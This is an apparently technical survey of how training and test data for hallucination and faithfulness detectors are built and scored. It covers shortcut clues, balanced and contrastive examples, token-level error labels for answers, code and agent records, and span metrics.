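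Xin then trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning. One used the original questions. The other used a version in which a language model had paraphrased every option, right or wrong, to remove the difference in style. (For code, it changed only names, formatting and comments, because a paraphrase might have fixed the inserted bug.) Both copies then took a test with all options paraphrased, and another in which one wrong option had its original wording back. The measure of reliance on the clue was

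gap = accuracy with all options paraphrased − accuracy with one wrong option in its original wording

The gap was 0.021 for the copy trained on the original questions and 0.027 for the other copy. Xin concludes that the model did not exploit the clue, at least with this amount of training.

The evidence for this is weak. Xin trained each copy only once, for 60 steps, and the difference between the gaps is about five of the 900 test questions. The models also learned very little. Guessing among the four options would get 25% right, and the models got 28% and 30% on the original questions and 21% and 23% on the paraphrased ones.

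The test also probably could not have caught the shortcut. Xin expected a model that preferred authentic text to favor the wrong option with its original wording. But a language model had written that option too, so a model that had learned to avoid machine-written options might have avoided it, which would shrink the gap or make it negative.

Xin is still right to separate finding a clue from showing that a model uses it. ReMBERT and mDeBERTa had the same training data, but ReMBERT relied on authorship much more. The strength of the clue probably also matters, and the clue in GooseReason is far weaker than a phrase that ends 99% of the examples in a class.

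The direct test of whether a detector relies on a suspected clue is to add the clue to supported examples and count how many the detector newly flags. The faithful rewrites by Aristombayeva and colleagues are a test of this kind. With *ToolHACE*, a developer could train one detector on the original data and another on the repaired data, then compare how often each flags supported replies that end in "Would you like...".

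## Pairing and balancing examples to remove shortcuts

Fixing clues one at a time, as Ivanov and colleagues did with "Would you like...", works only for clues that someone has noticed. A developer can make every clue in the claims useless at once by using each claim twice, once with a source that supports it and once with a source that doesn't.

### Why pairing works

Let q(c) = P(y = 1 | c) be the share of examples with claim c that are supported. A classifier that sees only the claim has to treat all these examples alike. It is right on a share q(c) of them if it answers "supported" and on a share 1 − q(c) if it answers "unsupported". Its best accuracy on this claim is the larger of the two, and its best accuracy on the whole dataset is the average over all examples:

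A = E[max(q(c), 1 − q(c))]

If every claim occurs equally often with each label, q(c) is always 1/2 and A is 50%. Neither a larger model nor one that has memorised every claim can do better. If only half of the examples are balanced this way and each claim in the other half has a single label, A rises to 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75%.

Scoring by pair makes it even clearer when a classifier ignores the evidence. SciClaimEval, a test set described in *SciTrue* (2026), presents each scientific claim twice, once with its original table or figure and once with a slightly altered copy. A system gets credit for a pair only if it labels both examples correctly. A claim-only classifier gives both examples the same label, so it scores 0%.

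The source can still reveal the label. Suppose one example pairs the claim "Work on the Elm Street bridge will cost $4 million" with the full news item, and the other pairs the same claim with the item minus its first sentence. The shortened item begins "Engineer Maria Ortiz said the work will take eight months" and never identifies the work. A classifier that sees only the source can learn to label examples with such gaps as unsupported, and by the formula, with the source in place of the claim, its accuracy can reach 100%. Deletions that fail to remove the claim's support, which were common in *MiniCheck*'s data before filtering, make this worse because only the traces of the cut then separate the two labels.

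The remedy is to use two claims and two sources:

| | "The work will cost $4 million." | "The work will cost $9 million." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item that gives the cost as $4 million | supported | unsupported |
| Item that gives the cost as $9 million | unsupported | supported |

Every claim and every source now appears once with each label, so a detector can't predict the label from either one alone. The same design works with deletions if each source is missing a different fact. One version could omit the cost and the other the duration, with one claim about the cost and one about the duration.

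A detector can still solve all four examples by checking whether the claim's number occurs in the source. It would then accept the $4 million claim even when the source gives that figure as the road budget. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) uses the XOR function to explain why balancing can't remove every clue of this kind. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so predicting the output requires both inputs. Balancing the combinations of inputs as well would leave nothing to learn. The labels in the table also depend on the combination of claim and source, so the detector has to examine the two together.

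Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that balancing discards useful world knowledge, such as who is president when a text doesn't name the president. This matters less for faithfulness, where the label depends on the source, although a detector still needs common sense to interpret the source.

### Contrastive evidence

In FEVER, a large fact-checking dataset with unpaired claims, a model can often predict the label from the claim alone. Crowdworkers wrote the claims from Wikipedia and often made false ones by adding a negation, so 83% of the training claims containing "did not" are refuted. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on only the claims and got 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three labels. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) uses only the supported and refuted claims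 and reports 79.1% accuracy without the evidence and 92.2% with it.

To test detectors without these clues, Schuster, Shah and colleagues wrote a new claim and a new source stating the opposite fact for each of 239 FEVER examples. They then paired both claims with both sources in each case, which gave 956 examples in sets of four, like the table above. An ordinary BERT detector that saw both claim and evidence scored 86.2% on FEVER but 58.3% on the new examples.

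They considered a training set of this kind too expensive and changed the weights of existing examples instead. If "did not" mostly occurs in refuted claims, their method gives more weight to claims that contain it but are not refuted. This raised BERT's accuracy on the new examples to 61.6% and lowered it on FEVER to 84.6%. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), CLEVER instead adjusts the model's output by subtracting the output of a claim-only model from that of a model that also receives the evidence.

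In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built VitaminC, a large paired training set drawn mainly from Wikipedia's edit history. Annotators read 304,671 edited sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. For each of these, where possible, they wrote one claim that only the old version supports and one that only the new version supports.

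Suppose an article's estimate for the Elm Street work changes from $4 million to $5 million. The two claims might be that the work will cost less than $4.5 million and that it will cost more. The instructions told annotators to avoid copying exact phrases and values, so a detector can't rely on searching the source for the claim's number. Word overlap is a clue to the label in FEVER. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average overlap between claim and evidence is 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted ones and 54% for those with too little evidence.

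Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay trained ALBERT-base, a small pretrained model, on several combinations of data. The first three result columns below give accuracy in percent. The adversarial claims come from a competition to fool FEVER-trained models. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims for which the model changed its verdict when the evidence changed to contradict that verdict.

| Training data | FEVER | Adversarial claims | Symmetric examples | Verdict changed |
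| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | 95.1 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 55.5 |
| FEVER and MNLI | 95.6 | 64.0 | 85.7 | 61.9 |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2 | 68.8 | 91.6 | 85.9 |
| VitaminC | 74.6 | 71.4 | 90.2 | 84.1 |

Adding MNLI helped much less than adding VitaminC, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gains. Another experiment kept the training set at 100,000 examples and varied the proportions of FEVER and VitaminC. Accuracy on the adversarial and symmetric examples rose with the share of VitaminC.

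The adversarial column is the fairest test. About a third of VitaminC is FEVER examples that annotators extended in the same way as the symmetric test examples, which inflates the scores in the last two columns. The FEVER score in the bottom row may be low partly because the shortcuts that help on FEVER's own test set are missing.

Writing claims by hand is expensive. CrossAug (2021), a baseline in *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (2023), automates this by generating contrasting claims and evidence from supported examples.

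### Removing evidence without leaving a gap

To avoid sources that read as if text were missing, Atanasova and colleagues used a program that removes either whole sentences or optional parts of a sentence, such as a date, an adjective or a subordinate clause, so that what remains is grammatical. For example, it could remove "on Tuesday" from "The council voted 7-2 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge", leaving a claim about the day without support.

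Three detectors often failed to notice when text needed to support a claim had been cut from the source. In 1,000 examples where all three still considered the evidence sufficient, human annotators found it insufficient in 430. In 1,000 examples where all three considered it insufficient, the annotators agreed in 972. The researchers therefore created new training examples for each detector by labeling a shortened source as unsupported when the other two detectors judged it insufficient.

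They also made supported examples that look suspicious. They took the sentence from the same document that shares the most words with the claim and appended it to the full evidence. They then paired the claim with that sentence alone to make another unsupported example. A detector that relies on extra material or word overlap will get some of these wrong.

Adding the new examples raised macro-F1 on the human-checked cuts by 6 to 17 points, depending on the model and dataset. But those cuts came from the same program as the new examples. On the original test sets, which are a better guide to general benefit, the gain was at most 2.6 points. The researchers also tried a contrastive loss, which pulls the model's internal representations of the original and extended evidence together and pushes those of insufficient evidence away. Adding the examples to the training data worked better than this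 loss on the human-checked cuts for eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

### Giving both classes the same style

A developer who can't pair every claim can still remove authorship as a clue by having one model write both classes. The best evidence is that Zhang and colleagues' detector did worse when GPT-4 had rewritten only the unsupported chatbot responses. Its macro-F1 fell much further, to 0.509, when GPT-4 had rewritten only the supported ones. Style can't explain much of that larger drop, because the rewrites used as supported examples contained errors almost as often as the original responses.

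Generating all the examples with one model doesn't guarantee a consistent style, because the instructions differ between types of example. *HalluGuard* uses parallel prompts for supported, contradictory and unverifiable claims, but its prompt for contradictions requires an error "identifiable as incorrect upon a quick read", which may produce claims that look odd even without the source.

Varying the generator should stop a detector from learning one model's habits, provided the same mixture of models writes both classes. If five models write the errors and people write the supported text, the detector can still infer the label from who wrote the text. Ivanov and colleagues combined edits by a language model with edits by a program for this reason, but they did not measure the effect. They also did not compare detectors trained on the data before and after their repairs. The advice to put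 suspicious phrases in both classes, and to paraphrase the supported examples so that they aren't all close copies of the source, therefore rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

Yin and colleagues used a broader version of this idea in *DocNLI*. Much of their data consists of news articles with human-written summaries, and they made unsupported summaries by replacing words, names or sentences. A classifier given only the summaries did surprisingly well because it could recognise the altered ones. The researchers therefore added examples in which a summary serves as the source:

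| Source | Claim | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article | Original summary | supported |
| Article | Altered summary | unsupported |
| Altered summary plus one generated sentence | The same altered summary | supported |
| Altered summary | Original summary | unsupported |

Original and altered summaries now occur equally often with each label. A claim-only classifier trained on the resulting data had an F1 of 22.0% on the test set, compared with 19.9% for guessing and 61.2% for a model that also received the source. Yin and colleagues report no claim-only score for the data before this change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

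Despite the low score, the test claims do contain a clue. An altered summary in the test set is always unsupported, because the researchers left out examples like those in the third row as trivial. The claim-only classifier couldn't use this clue because it had learned in training to ignore whether a summary was altered.

A detector could still fit all four rows without comparing the texts, just by recognising whether the claim is an altered summary and whether the source is an article. The label is again the XOR of two features, and a claim-only baseline can't reveal this shortcut.

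### Dropping examples that a weak model solves

A developer can also run a weak model over the data and discard the examples it gets right, on the theory that they are easy or contain shortcuts. Lei and colleagues did this with their examples from HotpotQA, using a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI. They did not train a detector without the filter, so the filter's effect is unknown.

This kind of filtering raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled and the weak model judges 80% of all examples correctly. It disagrees with the label on 190 of the 950 correctly labelled examples and on 40 of the 50 mislabelled ones. If only those 230 examples are kept, 17% of the data is mislabelled, up from 5%. The label filter in FaithLens does the opposite and drops examples where a strong model disagrees with the label, which improved the detector.

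The benefit may not last, either. Schwartz and Stanovsky point to HellaSWAG, a set of commonsense questions filtered this way. The first models scored 47% on it, and larger ones soon reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that stronger models find subtler clues, although some of the improvement presumably came from better commonsense reasoning.

### Class ratio and mixing datasets

If 80% of the training examples are supported, a detector can get 80% right by always accepting. Equal classes avoid this, but they also affect the scores. Suppose a share π of the training claims are supported, and a share π′ where the detector will be used. By Bayes' rule, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

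p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

With π = 0.5 and π′ = 0.9, a score of 0.3 should become 0.79. The formula assumes that only the ratio changes, which is doubtful if the training errors are constructed and the real ones are natural. The examples that Lei and colleagues made from question-answering datasets are 83% supported, which may be one reason their gains depended so much on tuning the threshold.

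The ratio of supported to unsupported examples should also be similar in each part of a mixture. Suppose a developer combines a constructed set that is 80% unsupported with an equally large human-labelled set that is 80% supported. The combined set is balanced, but a detector can reach 80% accuracy just by recognising which set an example comes from. *When More is Less* (2023) studied this problem in hospital data, where the share of patients with a disease differs between hospitals. Equalising the shares often improved the models but sometimes didn't, partly because it meant discarding data. By the same reasoning, a developer should balance the labels within each domain and each range of lengths, though none of these studies tests that for faithfulness detectors.

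Mixing sources of data does seem to help. Removing both of Lei and colleagues' additions cost their DeBERTa detector 3.1 points of balanced accuracy, while removing only one cost 0.5 points or less. Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MedHallu, a set of medical questions with constructed wrong answers, and on HaluEval:

| Training data | F1 on MedHallu | F1 on HaluEval |
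| --- | --- | --- |
| MedHallu | 0.729 | 0.627 |
| HaluEval | 0.675 | 0.793 |
| Both | 0.759 | 0.753 |

(One of their tables gives the last figure as 0.733.) Training on both sets avoided the large drop on the unfamiliar one but somewhat reduced performance on HaluEval. Both sets are constructed, however, and none of these experiments varies the share of human-labelled real outputs in a mostly constructed training set, so there is little basis for recommending a particular share.

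### Ordering by difficulty

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether a detector learns better when it sees easy examples first. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to give a preferred text a higher probability relative to a rejected one. The rejected texts were hallucinated answers. A *MiniCheck* model scored how well the source supported each one, and higher-scoring answers counted as harder examples. The researchers dropped answers that scored below 0.25 and presented the rest from easiest to hardest.

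| Model | MedHallu F1, random | MedHallu F1, ordered | HaluEval F1, random | HaluEval F1, ordered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.528 | 0.664 | 0.446 | 0.611 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.631 | 0.753 |

The smaller model's gains mean very little. Its accuracy after ordered training was 52.7% on MedHallu and 46.8% on HaluEval, about what guessing would give. A model that flagged every answer in a balanced set would get an F1 of about 0.67, so the smaller model had mostly learned to flag more. The larger model's accuracy was 78.2% and 76.7%, which makes its gains more credible. But Pandit and colleagues describe the baseline as random selection of examples, so the two training sets may have differed in more than order.

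Their test of different cut-offs suggests that the choice of examples has some effect. With no cut-off, the larger model's F1 was 0.743 on MedHallu and 0.744 on HaluEval, slightly below the ordered results in the table. Keeping the easy examples but dropping the hardest, with scores above 0.75, lowered F1 to 0.729 and 0.699. The hardest examples were apparently useful, even though some may be supported answers with the wrong label. However, the MedHallu F1, precision and accuracy for this last run are identical to those of the model trained on MedHallu alone, so one of the tables may contain a copying error.

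### Keeping partners together

Matched examples share a claim or a source, so a random split will often put one example in the training set and its match in the test set. This can lower the test score, because a detector that has memorised a claim's training label will give the wrong answer on the matching test example. It can also raise the score if the detector has already seen the source with several other claims, an advantage it won't have on new documents.

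The solution is to keep each group of related examples on one side of the train/test split. VitaminC splits its data by Wikipedia article and follows FEVER's split where the articles overlap. Ivanov and colleagues removed every training example whose dialogue also occurs in the test set, and lost many supported examples as a result. Claims can also be variants of one another without sharing a source. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) groups such claims into families and drops seven of 100 sampled claims because their families occurred in training data used elsewhere in the project. It also resamples whole families when estimating uncertainty, since ten variants of one claim provide less evidence than ten unrelated claims. None of these papers reports how much the scores would have changed with a random split, but splitting by group is easy enough to be worth doing without that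 evidence.

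## Marking errors inside long answers, code and tool output

When a model writes an 1,800-character code fix with one wrong method name, a detector that gives only a yes-or-no verdict leaves the user to search the whole fix for the mistake. Some detectors therefore mark the unsupported words, and they need training examples that label such words within the answer.

### Labels for single tokens

Suppose the correct answer is "The work will take eight months and cost $4 million", and a program replaces "$4 million" with "$9 million". The program knows exactly where it made the change, so it can label every token:

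| Token | The | work | will | take | eight | months | and | cost | $ | 9 | million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here a label of 1 means unsupported. The detector reads the source, the question and the answer, and estimates the probability that each answer token is unsupported. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as for whole claims, averaged over the answer's tokens. Source and question tokens have no labels, so they don't count towards the loss.

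A deletion leaves no words to mark, as in the refilled sentences of Zhou and colleagues. If the news item also says that the bridge will not reopen before winter, and a program deletes "not" from that statement in a correct answer, every label stays 0 although the statement is now false. A developer can avoid this by treating the edit as a replacement of "will not reopen" with "will reopen" and marking the new phrase. This method does not work for an answer that only leaves out the cost, because none of its words are wrong.

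When the developer cuts the source instead, the error is in the unchanged answer. Ivanov and colleagues compare the answer with the tool output from before the cut and mark the values that the cut left unsupported.

Someone has to decide where a natural error begins and ends. *RAGTruth*'s annotators did this by hand, and one of their examples shows that the boundaries can be debatable. The source says that the third quartile splits off the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%. The response says "the highest 75%", and the annotator marked "highest 75%". Marking only "highest" or only "75%" would have been just as reasonable, because correcting either one repairs the sentence.

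Annotators can disagree widely about which text is hallucinated. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a study of errors in text that models wrote about images, reports that 80% to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of three annotators, partly because some annotators also marked correct details about a misidentified object.

LLM judges can mark where errors start and end more cheaply, but they also make mistakes. When *LEMON*'s judge flagged too much, it usually marked whole clauses. In 1.7% of its flagged passages, the judge listed the passage as an error and then wrote that the source supported it. These passages stayed flagged because the software used only the list.

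*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) combined error marks from four models. The models looked for mistakes in mathematical solutions rather than checking text against a source, but the labelling problems are the same. Models often paraphrase the passages they mark as wrong, so another model first matched each quotation to the exact words of the solution, which worked for 98.1% of the quotations. A weighted average of the four models' marks then gave each token a label between 0 and 1, so a token that only some of them marked got a low value instead of a yes or no.

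They also changed the loss, because faulty tokens are rare. If 5 of 100 tokens are faulty, they give each faulty token a weight of 0.95 and each correct one a weight of 0.05, so that both groups have the same total weight. Without this, a detector can get a low loss by marking almost no tokens as faulty.

### LettuceDetect

In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained ModernBERT on *RAGTruth* in this way, without the reweighting. The model reads up to 4,096 tokens, enough for every example in the dataset. The detector joins neighbouring tokens with a hallucination probability above 0.5 into one marked passage, called a span.

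To score the spans, Kovács and Recski count characters. Precision is the share of the detector's marked characters that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' characters that the detector found. The table gives F1 in percent for the larger version, which has 396 million parameters, and for the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B from the *RAGTruth* paper:

| | Answers to questions | Venue descriptions | Summaries | All |
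| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding faulty responses, LettuceDetect | 70.2 | 88.5 | 59.7 | 79.2 |
| Marking the faulty words, LettuceDetect | 64.4 | 60.0 | 44.6 | 58.9 |
| Marking the faulty words, Llama-2-13B | 58.2 | 53.5 | 38.6 | 52.7 |

The gap between the first two rows is largest for venue descriptions. Most of these descriptions contain an error, so a detector that marks the wrong phrase often still correctly flags the description as faulty.

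### Code, tool output and structured documents

*RAGTruth* contains almost nothing that resembles programming work. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built 74,285 new examples from code, tool output, research papers, README files and Wikipedia pages, and inserted errors in half of them.

The code examples come from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues and programmers' fixes. The source is the repository before the fix and a short request that a model rewrote from the issue. The correct answer is the real fix, shown as a whole function, a fragment or an instruction such as "replace Y with Z".

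1. Gemma 4 31B proposes one or two small edits, each as a pair of strings: the original text and its faulty replacement. It might swap a real method for a plausible one that doesn't exist.
2. A program makes the replacement and records its position. In `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, only `set_active_device` gets a mark.
3. The program rejects the edit if the original string occurs more than once, if the change covers too much of the answer, if it contains a giveaway such as "incorrect", or if the invented name already exists in the source.

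About half of the attempts failed these checks. Even correct fixes often call functions defined in files that the source doesn't include, and a detector can't tell these functions from invented ones. The researchers therefore added the missing definitions and looked up the signatures of functions from outside libraries.

The researchers reviewed all 2,038 code test examples, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagging possible problems, and kept 2,015. The review tightened 235 error boundaries, or roughly one in eight, given just under two errors per faulty answer. The position of each edit was known exactly, but an edit can replace more text than it needs to. Nobody reviewed the training examples, so their boundaries are probably about as loose as the test boundaries were before review.

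The main detector is a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, which writes out the faulty strings and a category for each. A program then finds those strings in the answer. A second detector, mmBERT-base, is a token classifier with 307 million parameters. Both were trained on the new examples plus RAGTruth and PsiloQA.

| Test data | Span F1, 2B model | Span F1, mmBERT | Finding faulty answers (F1), 2B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
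| README files | 0.866 | 0.751 | 0.984 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.974 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.579 | 0.942 |
| PsiloQA | 0.732 | 0.714 | 0.966 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.588 | 0.907 |
| Code | 0.602 | 0.508 | 0.835 |
| *RAGTruth* | 0.574 | 0.528 | 0.818 |
| All | 0.689 | 0.642 | 0.921 |

Both of the 2B model's scores are lower on *RAGTruth*, the only part of the test set with natural errors, than on code, which Kovács and colleagues call the most difficult source. Its span F1 on *RAGTruth* is also slightly below the 0.589 that the original LettuceDetect reached with a fifth of the parameters and far less data. The additional constructed data evidently did little to help the model mark natural errors, though it may have helped it find faulty responses, where F1 rose from 79.2% to 81.8%.

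The very high scores on README files and Wikipedia pages would be easier to interpret with a baseline that is given only the answer. The same model wrote both the correct answers and the edits for these sources, which should at least remove authorship as a clue.

### Detectors that flag all code

Kovács and colleagues also gave the code test set to four detectors that judge whole answers. The last column is calculated from their precision and recall and is approximate:

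| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sound answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 87% |
| Lynx-8B | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 68% |
| Granite-Guardian-4.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 81% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Rule that flags every answer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 100% |

Because 50.3% of the answers are faulty, a rule that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.67. MiniCheck-7B does no better than this rule, so its verdict carries no information on this data. The other three have a lower F1 than the rule and barely separate faulty answers from sound ones.

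This is partly because the definition of "supported" is broader for code, where it also covers a change that does what the user requested. A bug fix adds code that isn't in the repository yet, so a detector trained to check whether a document states something will reject it. The answer-level detectors learned that narrower rule, so their scores on code are little evidence of how well they apply it to documents.

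Large general models had the same trouble even with instructions. Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, reached a span F1 of 0.186 with a general prompt and 0.216 with one written for code. With the code prompt, it found 59% of the faulty characters, but only 13% of the characters it marked were faulty. The original LettuceDetect reached a span F1 of 0.172.

### Agent records

An agent (a model that plans and calls tools over many turns, such as a coding assistant) can make a mistake before its final answer and then build on it. HALUCHECK, a benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, contains about 15,000 pairs of agent records, with an error inserted into one record of each pair, and about 27,000 pairs of factual texts in English and Chinese. Only the agent records concern faithfulness. The detector gets no source for the factual texts, so they test knowledge of the world.

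To make an error, a language model changes one turn and then adjusts the later turns so that the record stays coherent. If a user asks an agent what the Elm Street work will cost, the three types might look like this:

- Planning: the agent assumes without evidence that the state is paying half, and plans its search around that.
- Tool use: the agent looks up the Oak Street bridge.
- Perception: the database returns $4 million, and the agent reads it as $9 million.

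The detector has to find the earliest faulty turn, because later turns may repeat the wrong $9 million figure, and marking every wrong number would not show where the problem began. People who checked 100 records per language found that 92% of the English changes and 84% of the Chinese ones were valid, compared with about 98% for the factual texts.

The best of 14 prompted models, none newer than May 2026, judged 72.4% of the English records and 64.6% of the Chinese ones correctly. Guessing would give 50%. Only two models scored above 53% in Chinese. Invalid changes may explain some of the errors, but not scores that close to chance.

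Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 5,000 examples each of Chinese text, English text and English agent records. Both models improved on held-out HALUCHECK examples. On outside data, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. The errors in the outside text were also constructed, and the English ones were newly generated wrong answers to HaluEval questions, so a mismatch between constructed and natural errors can't fully explain the decline. The models had apparently learned patterns specific to HALUCHECK.

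The benchmark may still be useful for ranking models. Across the 14 models, accuracy on its English texts correlated at 0.95 with accuracy on a set of natural errors. Qiu and colleagues report strong correlations for agents as well, but the correlation for accuracy is only 0.17. For recall it is 0.87, which could mean only that models that flag many records in one dataset also flag many in the other.

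### Other languages

Inserted errors are attractive for languages in which nobody has marked natural ones. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) built MultiWikiQHalluA, a dataset with 5,000 faulty answers in each of 215 languages. They gave GPT-5-mini a Wikipedia article, a question and the correct answer, and had it rewrite the answer with a wrong fact, date or number. A random setting, usually low, specified how blatant the error should be.

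GPT-5-mini also reported the positions of its changes. Any token that overlaps one of them gets the label 1, so a pure deletion again leaves nothing to mark. Positions reported by the model are less reliable than those from a program that makes the replacement itself, and Thoresen and Smart describe no check of them.

They trained detectors for 30 European languages. On constructed test errors, the F1 for unsupported tokens was 0.87 in Danish and 0.86 in German. They then used four of the detectors to estimate how often other models hallucinate. The detectors flagged errors in 60% of Qwen3-0.6B's Icelandic answers and 7% of its English answers.

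Small models are probably worse in Icelandic, but the size of the gap is in doubt. Thoresen and Smart warn that the detectors may raise more false alarms in languages with less data. The training data could add to this problem, because all the correct answers are copied word for word from the articles. A detector could learn to mark any wording that isn't in the article, and Icelandic words change form so often that a correct answer may well need a form the article doesn't use.

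The alternative is to translate natural errors, which requires a translation that preserves the error marks. In *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG applications*, Verdha (2025) had a language model translate *RAGTruth* into German and trained a detector that found faulty responses with an F1 of 75.0%, only about four points below the English LettuceDetect.

### Comparing span detectors

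Huang and Lane built SHAM-Bench from 6,461 human-annotated examples in six datasets. The first two detectors in the table were trained on RAGTruth and the third on PsiloQA. The other two are prompted models. All scores are span F1.

| Detector | Questions with passages | Venue descriptions | Summaries | Open questions | Biographies | Translation | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
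| Llama-2-13B (*RAGTruth*) | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.469 | 0.367 | 0.354 | 0.398 | 0.518 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.541 | 0.324 | 0.198 | 0.382 | 0.482 |
| ModernBERT (PsiloQA) | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.359 | 0.338 | 0.363 | 0.216 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.495 | 0.402 | 0.525 | 0.435 | 0.498 |
| OLMo-3-7B, optimised prompt | 0.790 | 0.360 | 0.451 | 0.348 | 0.317 | 0.343 | 0.435 |

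Huang and Lane conclude that fine-tuned detectors do well on data like their training data and poorly elsewhere, while GPT-5-mini performs more consistently. This is consistent with the first two columns, where all the data comes from *RAGTruth*. The PsiloQA detector marks far too much text as wrong where errors are rare, and Huang and Lane count errors in 96% of its training examples. But it beat a *RAGTruth*-trained model on Mu-SHROOM, where errors are common.

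The first column is misleading, however. Kovács and Recski report a span F1 of 64.4% for LettuceDetect on the same kind of answers, well below the 0.833 here. The score here is probably higher because Huang and Lane calculate F1 for each answer and then average the results. An answer with no human marks seems to score 1 if the detector marks nothing, and most of these answers have no human marks.

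OLMo's results support the same conclusion. On questions with passages, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.79, both for spans and for whole sentences. A model that marked almost nothing would be expected to score like this, because its score would be close to the share of answers without human marks. OLMo scores higher than GPT-5-mini on these questions, but it probably doesn't find many errors. Anyone who uses such an average should also report the score of an empty output.

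Huang and Lane also examined the human marks that GPT-5-mini missed. Its output at least partly overlapped 74.9% of the marks. They used GPT-5.4 to classify the other 2,524, and it attributed 64% to labelling errors. That share is hard to trust because the two models are related, but *RAGTruth* is known to have many faulty labels.

### Why the boundaries matter

When the detector and the annotator find the same error but mark different words, the score depends on the metric. Suppose the annotator marks "cost $9 million", which has 15 characters:

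| Detector marks | Exact match | Character F1 | Character IoU | Span Coverage F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cost $9 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $9 million | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1 |
| and cost $9 million | 0 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0 |

Character IoU (intersection over union) is the number of characters marked by both the detector and the annotators, divided by the number marked by either. Belikova and Rykov propose a metric whose precision is the share of the detector's spans that lie entirely inside an annotated span, and whose recall is the share of annotated spans that contain a whole detector span. They want to avoid penalizing a detector for marking only the incorrect number when annotators marked a longer phrase containing it.

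They compared the metrics on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, which keeps each annotator's marks separate. It has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks, about 11 per answer. When two annotators had both marked something in an answer but their marks differed, one annotator's spans lay inside the other's in 22.3% of pairs.

Belikova and Rykov then treated each annotator in turn as the detector. They scored that person's marks against the characters that most of the other annotators had marked, and against those that any of them had marked. The third column covers 376 cases in which the annotator's spans lay strictly inside the others' combined marks. In the last column, an artificial detector marks one character in each annotated span.

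| Metric | Against the majority | Against all marks combined | Spans inside the combined marks | One character per span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the third column, scores for the same human marks range from 0.032 to 1.000. The metric that scores 1.000 does so by definition, so the score is not evidence that the metric is better. The last column shows this metric's weakness, and Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting the metric together with a measure of overlap.

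The first column also gives a rough idea of what a detector could achieve. A Mu-SHROOM annotator reaches a character F1 of 0.653 against the majority of the other annotators, so a detector with a similar score may be about as good as the labels allow. The 2B model scores 0.866 on README files, but a single procedure set all the error boundaries in that data, for both training and testing, and the model could learn where that procedure puts them. Its higher score therefore doesn't mean that it finds errors better than people do.

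## Test sets and scores for detectors

The choice of metric is only one of the things that determine a detector's score. Belikova and Rykov treat the score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together. In slightly simplified notation, the score of detector d on benchmark B is

S(d; B) = average over the examples in B of μ( Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ )

Here x is the task, y is the model's output, and E is the evidence, such as the news item. The detector might return a probability of support for each sentence, while the benchmark has a single label ℓ for the whole answer. Π stands for the steps that turn the first into the second, such as applying a threshold and combining the sentences. The metric μ then compares the resulting verdict with the label. (F1 doesn't quite fit the formula because it is not an average over examples.)

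Suppose a detector gives the two sentences of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 of being supported, and the threshold is 0.5. The answer counts as unsupported if every sentence has to pass, but as supported if only the average has to pass, because the average is 0.65. The two verdicts differ only because Π has changed, since the detector is the same.

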